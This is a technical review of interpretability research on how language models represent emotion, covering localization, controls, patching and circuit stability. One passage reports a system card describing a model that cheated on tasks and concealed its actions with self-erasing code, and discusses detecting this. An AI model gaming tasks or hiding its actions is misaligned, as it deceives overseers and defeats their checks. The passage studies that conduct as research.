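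Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give the clearest reason for caution about amplification. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads from which truthfulness could be read most accurately, then added a "truthful" direction to each head's output. The model's answers became more truthful and remained informative. The same procedure worked much worse on 16 random heads, a highly significant difference over 16 random draws. By the usual standards, this result localizes truthfulness to the selected heads.

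They then looked for the best possible edit at each location, instead of using a simple difference between averages, by training a small change to the heads' outputs that made the model favour true answers over false ones. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as the same kind of training applied to the attention outputs of every layer. It often worked just as well at the same random heads that had failed before. When they trained an edit at one random head at a time, five of 24 worked as well as the full training, and truthfulness wasn't easy to read from any of them.

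The random heads had failed at first partly because the edit was built from the same activation statistics used to select heads, so it suited the selected ones. Where a probe finds little signal, the average difference is small or noisy. The emotion study has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues gave each random neuron its own activation difference between emotions, which is tiny for most neurons. In Qwen, amplifying the top two neurons per layer raised the score by 28 to 82 points, while amplifying two random ones raised it by 0.07. The random neurons may have failed because they received almost no signal.

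The emotion results are still stronger in one respect than those of Wang and Veitch. Training an edit adjusts many numbers and can find whatever input happens to produce the desired output. Chenxi Wang and colleagues didn't train their additions to produce angry text. They used average differences from the model's own emotional runs, added at their original size on Llama. It is quite surprising that these differences in 560 components were enough, and it suggests that the rest of the model normally uses a signal these components carry. On Qwen, they had to double the differences, so the success there is weaker evidence about ordinary replies.

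Copying whole activations from one run to another stays closer to normal operation, because each component then has a value it actually had in a real run. Du and colleagues did this in both directions with their speech model. Copying emotional activations into the selected components during neutral runs restored most of the emotional shift, and copying neutral activations into them during emotional runs removed 75% to 86% of it. When they replaced the activations for the target emotion with those for a different emotion, the target's score fell in 47 of 48 cases, so the selected components don't merely make speech more emotional in general. These results are good evidence of a causal role, though the rest of the model was still running and the score was internal.

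A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics and predicted in advance that two late layers of the 40-layer model Phi-4-14B would contribute to the wrong sign but not respond to steering. Both layers pushed much more strongly than two control layers towards the sign that the model wrote, but subtracting the direction changed the sign in none of 146 cases at one layer and in four at the other. So the failure to steer for negative emotions in Qwen doesn't show that the model lacks components for them.

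### Fairer random controls

Wang and colleagues matched their random components to the selected ones by layer, which is important because the damage from random ablation can depend on which layers it affects. When *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from a small Qwen model, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose to 204,370 in the one draw that included layer 0 and averaged 350 in the draws without it.

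Two neurons in the same layer can still differ greatly in how much they add to the residual stream. The length of what a neuron adds is the size of its activation times the length of its output vector, $|n_u|\,\lVert w_u\rVert$. If a selected neuron has an activation of 3, a random one has an activation of 0.1, and their output vectors are equally long, zeroing the selected neuron moves the stream 30 times as far as zeroing the random one. The model's output might change more for that reason alone.

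Several recent studies of other behaviours match their controls more closely:

- **Activity:** *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 SAE features linked to self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B. It compared them with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Only the selected features reduced self-correction.
- **Length of what they write:** *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random SAE features to a control set until their combined output is about as long as that of the selected features.
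- **Size of the weights:** *DV-Lens* (2026) edits columns of a model's weight matrices to change how it handles a concept, and draws control columns of similar length. The edits succeeded 31% of the time on the selected columns and 3% on the controls, though with only one random draw per setting.
- **Size of the shift:** *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted neurons linked to one language away from their usual values for that language. It shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and they did about 1% as much damage.

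A localized set can therefore pass a strict control by a wide margin. But a stricter control can also shrink an effect, as Khan and colleagues found when they removed equal amounts of energy. In the grammar study, replacing the selected 1% of units with their averages lowered accuracy by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so almost three-quarters of the drop came from disturbing that many units, regardless of which ones.

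A good control for the emotion neurons would pair each selected neuron with another in the same layer that writes a vector of similar length in a different direction. The researcher would then have to judge the text rather than rely on the projection score, because the difference in direction would make the matched neurons fail on that score automatically.

A better control for amplification would shift 560 other components away from their usual activations by as many standard deviations as the selected ones. If the replies stayed neutral or became incoherent, that would be much stronger evidence that the selected components in particular control emotion. If shifting many other sets also produced anger, the selected set would be one of many that can trigger it.

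In Qwen, even the uniform controls raised doubts about the top-ranked heads. The strongest evidence for these heads is that amplifying them had a clearly different effect from amplifying random heads. However, that comparison gave each head its own activation difference, so it has the same weakness as the neuron comparison.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Wang and colleagues' overlap figures, 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for heads, mean little unless we know how much random sets would overlap. The paper doesn't specify how many of the 560 components are heads or how it calculates overlap, so estimating the random overlap requires assumptions about both.

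Suppose that half the components, 280, are heads. The model has 672 heads, so a head in the anger set has a 280/672 chance of also being in a random set for fear. The two sets would share about 117 heads on average, or 42% of each. The Jaccard index, another common measure of overlap, is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets, which here would be $117/(280+280-117)$, or about 0.26.

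The next table repeats the calculation for other splits. It assumes that the components are spread evenly over the layers, except in the third row.

| Heads in each set | Share of heads in common by chance | Jaccard index for heads | Share of neurons in common by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 21% | 0.12 | 0.18% |
| 280 | 42% | 0.26 | 0.12% |
| 280, with 5 per layer in half the layers and 15 in the others | 52% | 0.35 | 0.12% |
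| 420 | 63% | 0.45 | 0.06% |

The reported overlap of 0.454 can't establish shared attention pathways until the researchers publish how many of the components are heads and how they measured overlap. If half the components (280) are heads and 0.454 is the share of heads that two emotions have in common, the overlap is barely above chance, and it could be below chance if the heads are spread unevenly over the layers. If 0.454 is instead a Jaccard index, the two emotions share about 175 of the 280 heads rather than the expected 117, which is a real excess. But if 420 of the components are heads, chance alone would produce a Jaccard index of 0.45.

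For neurons, the conclusion doesn't depend on these details. The neuron sets are mostly different, as Wang and colleagues say, but they overlap far more than random sets would. Two random sets of 280 neurons out of 229,376 would share about a third of a neuron on average, while an overlap of 5.6% is about 16 neurons, or 46 times as many.

This excess doesn't prove that the shared neurons handle emotion in general, because a neuron that writes a long vector on every text, like neuron D, can rank high along many directions, whatever they mean. For a better baseline, one could rank the same neurons along pairs of random directions with the same cosine similarity as two emotion directions, then count how many top-ranked neurons appear in both lists.

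## Whether the components respond to emotion or to words and labels

A set of components can pass every control described so far and still respond to something that merely tends to accompany emotion. Four alternatives are relevant to the studies covered above:

| What the components may respond to | Example | A change that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words in the text | "furious" | Describe the situation without such words |
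| Topic | Funerals, however anyone feels about them | Use the same topic with different emotions |
| An instruction to adopt a tone | "Always reply in anger" | Ask for some other style, such as rhyme |
| The word that names the emotion in the answer | Preparing to write "fear" | Have the model answer with arbitrary letters |

A component that detects the word "furious" helps a model recognize anger, but not in a story that never names the emotion. Calling it an anger component would therefore be misleading.

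### Texts without emotion words

Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, tested the first alternative in *Whether, Not Which* by comparing two sets of texts. One has 80 accounts from crowd-enVENT that contain explicit emotion words. The other has 96 vignettes, written by Keeman, that convey emotion only through events and behaviour. In a vignette about grief, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The vignettes cover eight emotions, with three topics per emotion and four vignettes per topic. Grief, for example, can follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content.

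Keeman used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set of probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes, and another distinguished the eight emotions. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reichman and colleagues applied the same measure to single neurons.

In every model, the probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes with a score of at least 0.999. The table shows how early they reached that score and how well the other probes distinguished the eight emotions.

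| Model | Layer where emotional/neutral detection levels off | Eight emotions, with emotion words | Eight emotions, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

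The eight-way scores were 1% to 7% lower without emotion words, and the drop was smallest in the larger models. Keeman concludes that the models have two mechanisms, "affect reception", which detects emotional content early and without emotion words, and "emotion categorization", which partly depends on those words. Probes trained on texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. This is good evidence that the models respond to more than emotion words.

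However, it doesn't rule out that the probes detect the output word. They read the token just before the model names an emotion, so a probe could work on both sets because the model is preparing the same answer.

Keeman also checked whether the probes were just separating vivid stories from flat ones. At layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a probe gave 24 vivid descriptions of things like watchmaking and cave formations an average 4% probability of being emotional, compared with 99.9% for the vignettes. The average for the vivid descriptions was 32% at layer 0 and still about 17% at layer 7, although detection on the main texts had levelled off at layer 4. The early signal may therefore be rougher than the perfect scores suggest. Because those scores are already perfect, they can't be used to tell whether later layers improve the signal or larger models detect emotion better. The vivid descriptions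 also leave out people and anything at stake, so the probe might respond to people in serious situations, whatever they feel.

Removing emotion words from a text can leave other words that signal emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) expanded the set to 192 vignettes on six topics, each with a closely matched neutral text. In one pair, a father learns either that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund or that the fund has grown by four percent. A sentiment tool that mainly adds up scores for individual words still rated the vignettes differently from the neutral texts, and the words it picked up included "death" and "died". A word-count classifier trained on the vignettes would show how much of the probes' success requires more than vocabulary.

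Keeman wrote all the vignettes, and no independent readers have confirmed which emotion each one conveys. A small off-the-shelf emotion classifier chose the right emotion for only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this as a sign that the vignettes convey emotion through the situation rather than the vocabulary. But guessing among the classifier's seven categories would have scored 14.3%, and it tended to choose "disgust" for most emotions. Those categories also can't match Keeman's eight emotions one to one. If readers found some vignettes ambiguous too, the drop of 1% to 7% might come from unclear stories rather than missing words. The two sets of texts also differ in author and style. Comparing each vignette with a copy that includes an emotion word would avoid those differences.

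It remains unclear whether the components respond to emotion or to topic. Keeman tested whether vignettes about one emotion resemble each other across topics more than they resemble vignettes about other emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with four vignettes per topic, the tests had only about a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the results provide little evidence either way. Training a probe on two topics and testing it on the third would be a simple further check.

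### What patching transferred

Keeman also copied residual-stream activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another. This worked in 75% to 87.5% of cases between texts with emotion words and in 45% to 63% between vignettes. Surprisingly, copying from a text with emotion words into a vignette worked in 7 of 8 pairs with matching emotions, in each of the three models with detailed figures, and in all 17 pairs with different emotions, such as rage copied into a vignette about grief.

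Keeman reasons that a patch carrying rage should have interfered with recognizing grief. Since patching worked anyway, Keeman concludes that the patch carried a general signal that the text is emotionally important, or salient, and that the model identified the particular emotion from the vignette itself.

This explanation holds only if "worked" means that the model answered "grief". But *Whether, Not Which* defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text, which here is rage. By that definition, 17 successes out of 17 would mean that the patch did transfer rage, which is the opposite conclusion. A transfer of rage is plausible because Tak and colleagues found that the residual stream carries the answer from about the middle layers on, and Keeman's best layers for these pairs were all past the middle.

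The difference between 7 of 8 and 17 of 17 is also only one failed pair. If one of the 25 pairs failed at random, it would be a same-emotion pair about a third of the time. Counting how often the patched runs produced "rage", "grief" or something else would show what the patch transferred.

In the knockout experiments, Keeman removed one sublayer at a time. Removing the attention output of layer 9 in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Only 1 of the 16 attention sublayers caused a drop of more than 20% on texts with emotion words, compared with 12 on the vignettes. In the larger models, few or no sublayers caused a drop that large on either set.

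Keeman infers that recognizing emotion without emotion words requires more of a small model's layers. If so, a search that uses only texts with emotion words would miss components that the model needs for other texts. But the vignettes without emotion words may instead be harder, so that the model only narrowly favors the right answer and almost any disturbance makes it choose a wrong one. Testing the model on equally difficult questions about something other than emotion would help distinguish these explanations.

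### An instruction that names the emotion

Chenxi Wang and colleagues kept emotion words out of their event descriptions, but the six runs on each event differ only in the emotion named in the system prompt. After they subtracted each event's average, a linear probe classified the six emotions perfectly at layer 0.

At layer 0, the probe can only be detecting the word in the instruction. The attention heads there read earlier tokens that no other layer has processed, and those tokens differ between the runs only in that word.

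Later layers clearly process this word, since visible clusters form from layer 9 on. The components that Wang and colleagues selected might carry the word forward, follow an instruction about tone, or represent anger in a way that the model also uses when the prompt doesn't ask for anger. Amplifying the components worked on Llama, so they don't merely store the word without affecting the reply. But the added activations are the ones that the instruction normally causes, so adding them may be equivalent to giving the instruction.

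Changing the prompt could separate the word from the request:

| System prompt | Contains "anger" | Calls for an angry reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Always reply in anger." | Yes | Yes |
| "Never reply in anger." | Yes | No |
| "Reply like someone whose brother has just stolen from them." | No | Yes |
| "Reply like someone whose brother has just phoned them." | No | No |

Components that respond to the word should be active with the first two prompts, and components for an angry tone should be active with the first and third. A researcher could also replace the instruction with an event that provokes an angry reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' experiments with pictures came closer to this.

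The six emotions appear to share some attention heads. Asking for replies in rhyme or in the style of a lawyer would test whether these heads are specific to emotion, since a head that copies whatever style the instruction names would also rank high for every emotion.

### Recognizing fear or choosing the word "fear"

In Shu and colleagues' work, the problem arises in the late layers. Their prompt ends with "the emotion implied is:", so a late SAE feature may merely promote the word "fear" once earlier layers have recognized the emotion.

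Shu and colleagues partly tested whether the components respond to words rather than emotion. They removed every text containing any of the single words or two-word phrases most strongly associated with each label, then balanced the labels, which left 1,332 texts. With the feature multipliers they had already trained, the average F1 score on these texts rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about as much as on the full dataset. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the most obvious word cues in the input. They add that this control doesn't fully explain why some emotions are harder to recognize.

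Filtering the texts doesn't control for the output, because the model must still answer with one of the same six words. The trained multipliers might mainly correct a tendency to use some of those words too rarely. The average F1 score for disgust rose from 0.42 before training to 0.68 after, and the features for disgust tended to receive larger multipliers. Strengthening a feature that promotes the word "disgust" could produce this gain, even on a balanced dataset. Three reworded prompts gave similar gains in six of the seven models, but they asked for the same labels.

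To separate the two explanations, a researcher could assign the emotions to the letters A to F, change the assignment from one text to the next, and have the model answer with a letter. A feature that represents fear should still affect the answer, but one that promotes the word "fear" should not. The researcher could also ask whether the writer is likely to run away, because a correct answer depends on recognizing fear but doesn't name it.

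Features that determine which emotion word the model outputs belong in a circuit for naming emotions, but they may have no role when the model comforts a frightened user.

### What the emotion vectors respond to

Researchers who extract emotion vectors can better answer some of these objections. They usually average activations over stories, so the model isn't about to produce an answer word. The stories often avoid the emotion's name, and the model under study doesn't need to be told what tone to use. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write 125 stories for each of 23 emotions without using the emotion's name or a direct synonym, then took the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it read them. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person passages for its main comparison because role-play and first-person writing can shift the vector's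 direction.

Hollowell notes that when Claude writes all the stories, the vectors derived from them reflect emotion as Claude writes it in fiction. If Claude's frightened characters usually have trembling hands, a fear vector may partly represent trembling hands.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested their vectors on 12 messages they wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog's death. The matching vectors responded strongly, but some of the messages contain obvious cues, like "I want to scream".

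Their test with a painkiller is more convincing. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers change only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In early layers, the "terrified" vector's activity doesn't clearly differ between the two messages. In late layers, it is higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. Both messages use the same cheerful wording, so emotion words can't explain the difference.

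Negation shows a similar shift with depth. When a user says they don't feel an emotion, the vector for that emotion still activates on the emotion's name in early layers, but its activation falls to near zero by the late layers. Components that write along an emotion direction in early layers are therefore more likely than those in late layers to be responding to words.

### Emotions or situations

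The "terrified" vector might represent danger rather than terror, since nobody in the painkiller message is terrified. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this objection to emotion vectors in general. Under one hypothesis, a model has functional emotions, meaning internal representations that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence people's. Under the other, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain or whether someone is watching. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector for desperation would capture part of the representation of having few options left. Steering with it could then change the model's behaviour even if the model had no functional emotions.

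Peiris bases the argument on the system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In some episodes, the "desperate" vector became more active while the model was stuck on a task and less active once it found a way to cheat. But in other experiments, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and those for negative emotions made them rarer. A vector for perfectionism, which is a trait and not an emotion, reduced destructive actions just as one for paranoia did. Peiris argues that a shift towards careful, risk-aware situations would explain both effects.

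The system card also describes the model hiding what it had done, for example with code that erased itself. It analyses these episodes with SAE features for concealment and manipulation but gives no results for emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in these episodes. If their activation barely changes while the concealment features are strongly active, something important to the behaviour lies outside the directions that emotion vectors cover. The reverse test would use SAE features to check whether, in the cheating episodes, features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does.

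If emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment, that would be a good reason not to rely on them to detect it, but it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents when it is active. The order of activation wouldn't settle this either. In appraisal theory, a person judges a situation before feeling the emotion, so a representation of the situation should come first on both hypotheses, and it could affect behaviour partly through a representation of desperation. The situational hypothesis is also very flexible, because a researcher can describe almost any episode as a type of situation after seeing what the model did.

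A more direct test would use texts in which desperation and a lack of options don't occur together, such as one about a trapped climber who stays calm and one about a child desperate for a toy in a shop full of them. A vector for desperation should be more active for the child, while a vector for having few options should be more active for the climber. Researchers could then derive one vector from the contrast between desperate and calm, and another from the contrast between few and many options, and see which one raises the rate of cheating. The result would also affect localization, because a head that writes along the "desperate" vector might instead detect constraints in any planning problem.

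### Emotion concepts and emotional processes

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that this amounts to functional emotion. In their view, emotions function to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the individual and to reorganize how the individual responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while.

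They find partial support for the first function in Sofroniew and colleagues' results. But they think a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means, because brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because each vector averages 1,200 stories, so the method produces one vector per emotion even if individual cases vary a lot.

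On the second function, they argue that the model's computation has a fixed structure, so its emotion representations change the output in the same way any other context would. They would change their minds if such representations caused sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the types of response the system gives.

The structure is fixed, but the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens vary with the input, so part of their proposal can be tested now. Researchers could add a fear vector while a model reads a long report and measure whether its heads attend more to threats, whether this continues after they stop adding the vector, and whether it changes how the model handles unrelated tasks.

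Goldenberg and Gross's standard applies only when researchers claim that a circuit works as an emotion does in people. To claim that a circuit recognizes or expresses emotion, they need only show that its representation of the emotion concept holds up when the words, topic, instruction and answer format change.

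## Whether the same components are found again

The tests in the last section change the text and keep the list of components fixed. Researchers can also repeat the search and check whether it returns the same list. If searching with a new set of angry texts returns different heads and neurons, the original list may reflect the dataset or the method more than the model.

Researchers can repeat a search with new samples of the same task, new wordings, another discovery method or another model. Repeating it in another model can't show whether the same components are found again, because heads in different models have no fixed correspondence. The number in "head 7 of layer 10" is arbitrary, since swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Versions of one model before and after instruction training are an exception, because the later version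 starts from the earlier one's weights.

Most of the studies below measure overlap with the Jaccard index. When two lists of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of members they share. An index of 0.56 means they share 72% of their members, and an index of 0.8 means they share 89%.

### New samples of the same task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports the broadest test, covering five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and multiple-choice science questions. None of the tasks involves emotion. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers estimated how much every unit affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the units kept on at least half of the examples. They ran this analysis once with attention heads and entire MLP sublayers as the units, and again with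 single MLP neurons. The table gives results for the refined gradient estimate described earlier, except in the last row, which compares it with a related method called relevance patching.

| | Heads and MLP sublayers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
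| Overlap between two tasks' circuits (Jaccard) | 0.56 | Near 0 for most pairs |
| Overlap between two methods' circuits for one task (Jaccard) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The same heads and sublayers recur from example to example, but they aren't specific to a task. Neurons are task-specific and rarely recur. The high recurrence of heads and sublayers is less impressive than it seems, because the top 10% in Gemma 2 2B is 24 units, and nearly all of them were among the model's 26 MLP sublayers. A list that contains almost every MLP sublayer will look much the same for any task.

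Using SAE features instead of neurons didn't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the task's circuit made up 17.3% of an example's circuit on average, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and about a tenth of the size.

Features that recur across examples can be different from the ones that determine the answer. In the indirect-object task, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. An emotion study with a single prompt template could have the same problem. Chenxi Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their average score over hundreds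 of events, which doesn't show how many events each neuron ranks high on.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores vary across inputs in GPT-2 small. When they patched each connection and recorded its exact effect, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

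Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 480 independent events is accurate to about 5%. The list can still change, because a small error can move a component with a score near the cutoff onto or off the list.

To see how much the lists change, Méloux and colleagues redrew each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search, using three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The resulting circuits overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The index was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrase figure leaves out one of the tasks. Redrawing changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because redrawing is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under redrawing as the minimum for calling a circuit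 stable.

Many of their circuits also matched the full model poorly. The redrawn ones disagreed with it on 44% of inputs on average. Some of Llama's circuits for the indirect-object task had fewer than ten connections and disagreed on about 70% of inputs. More faithful circuits might be more stable.

### Mixed datasets and new wordings

A search averages its scores over a dataset, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition with entity binding, a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured normalized faithfulness.

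| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It is mostly a combination of the other two. 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness without being a single mechanism.

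"Emotion" could easily be a mixed dataset of this kind. Suppose that a model has one head for each of three emotions and a general head that helps with all of them:

| Effect on the right answer's score | Anger texts | Grief texts | Surprise texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger head | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Grief head | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Surprise head | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| General head | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

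A search on the pooled texts ranks the general head first, although it is not the most important head on any text. If the search keeps all four heads, the result is perfectly faithful and looks like one emotion circuit. Testing one emotion's circuit on texts about another would show that the emotions rely on partly different heads. The circuit for anger contains the anger head and the general head, and on grief texts it reproduces only 0.4 of the full 1.3, or 31%.

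Chenxi Wang and colleagues avoided this form of pooling by searching separately for each emotion. But a single emotion may also be a mixture. Shu and colleagues, for example, found two kinds of disgust.

Rai and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms within single tasks. They varied the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested each variant's circuit on its counterpart, for 136 pairs in three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 7 are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, since a one-way transfer may just mean that the harder variant uses all the components the easier one does, plus others. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first object and 0.27 on the eighth.

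The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. An emotion study should therefore test its circuits on new wordings as well as count the components they share.

Before searching for circuits, the researchers also tried grouping examples by which connections mattered for each one. This separated different tasks completely, and it kept the variants largely apart in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method could show whether a model's processing divides emotional texts by emotion, by topic or by something else.

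### Another discovery method

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the choice of method affected which heads and sublayers made up a circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. At least one of the methods must often be ranking units badly.

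One likely cause is that gradient estimates are linear. Suppose that patching changes a head's output from 1 to 3, and that the anger score equals the square of this output. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The slope at 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Another head with a linear effect of 5 would have a gradient estimate of 5, so it would rank higher even though its true effect is smaller.

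Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct this by adding a term for the curvature:

$$\Delta \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, $g$ is the gradient of the score and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. In the example, the new term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which brings the estimate to exactly 8. The relevant curvature comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, so earlier corrections that used only the curvature at the component itself missed most of it.

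Zhang and Wang also flag a component's estimate as possibly unreliable when the ratio of the new term to the original estimate exceeds 0.3. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, head 11 of layer 4 ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, so a top-20 list based on that estimate would omit it. Its ratio is 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

The correction doesn't always work. For the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, even five steps only reduced it from 53% to 49%.

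This problem affects the emotion neurons that Zhang, Sun and colleagues traced with gradients. Chenxi Wang and colleagues' ranking uses exact products, so it doesn't have this problem.

SAE features add another difficulty because many SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features at each token. One public SAE keeps 16 of 32,768. An attribution graph uses derivatives to predict how changing one feature would affect the features in the next layer, with the set of active features held fixed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of such SAEs and found that zeroing one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. Selecting the features again after the predicted change cut the median error from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

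However, reselection made predictions of the model's output worse, even though it improved predictions of the features. On verb agreement, the average error was 0.285 with reselection and 0.146 without it. Many of the features that enter or leave the active set therefore make little difference to what the model does. In a pair of SAEs whose features don't compete for places in the active set, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

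Li also trained SAEs from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from another SAE's features. Using all of the features recovered 85% of the graph, but using only the active ones recovered 47%. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. So two SAEs can contain much of the same information but produce different lists of active features.

Shu and colleagues avoided errors from derivatives by zeroing emotion features and running the model, but their list still depends on the SAE.

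### Two circuits with the same outputs

Better estimates and more data can't make the list unique if several circuits satisfy the same criteria. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Take an invented model that answers "fear" when a text describes a threat with no way out. Let $t$ be 1 if there is a threat and $w$ be 1 if there is a way out. The model has three neurons:

$$R = \max(0,\, t-w), \qquad S = t, \qquad T = \max(0,\, t+w-1)$$

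It answers "fear" when $R + S - T$ is above 0.5.

| Threat | Way out | R | S | T | Full model, R + S − T | R alone | S − T alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron R alone gives the right answer every time, and so do neurons S and T without R, although the two circuits share no neurons. The first circuit suggests that a single neuron detects inescapable threats, while the second suggests that one neuron responds to any threat and another cancels that response when there is a way out.

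Stricter criteria can show that both small circuits are incomplete. Each produces a score of 1 where the full model produces 2, so a measure based on scores would show that half is missing. Both circuits also fail the completeness test. For example, removing R doesn't change the full model's answers, but it leaves nothing in the circuit that contains only R.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, each with an average of over 500 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Training similar networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't make the explanation unique.

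In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a second indirect-object circuit while penalizing any connection that the first one used. Each circuit chose the right name every time when everything else was set to zero. The circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. The researchers conclude that the model has no unique circuit for the task.

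Their other results make this conclusion less convincing. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit; by chance, none would be expected to. Circuits made only of connections that recurred across searches stayed more than 90% accurate even when reduced to these 11, which looks like a common core. Chen and colleagues reply that they could avoid the three most important connections by searching separately on each of the task's two sentence templates.

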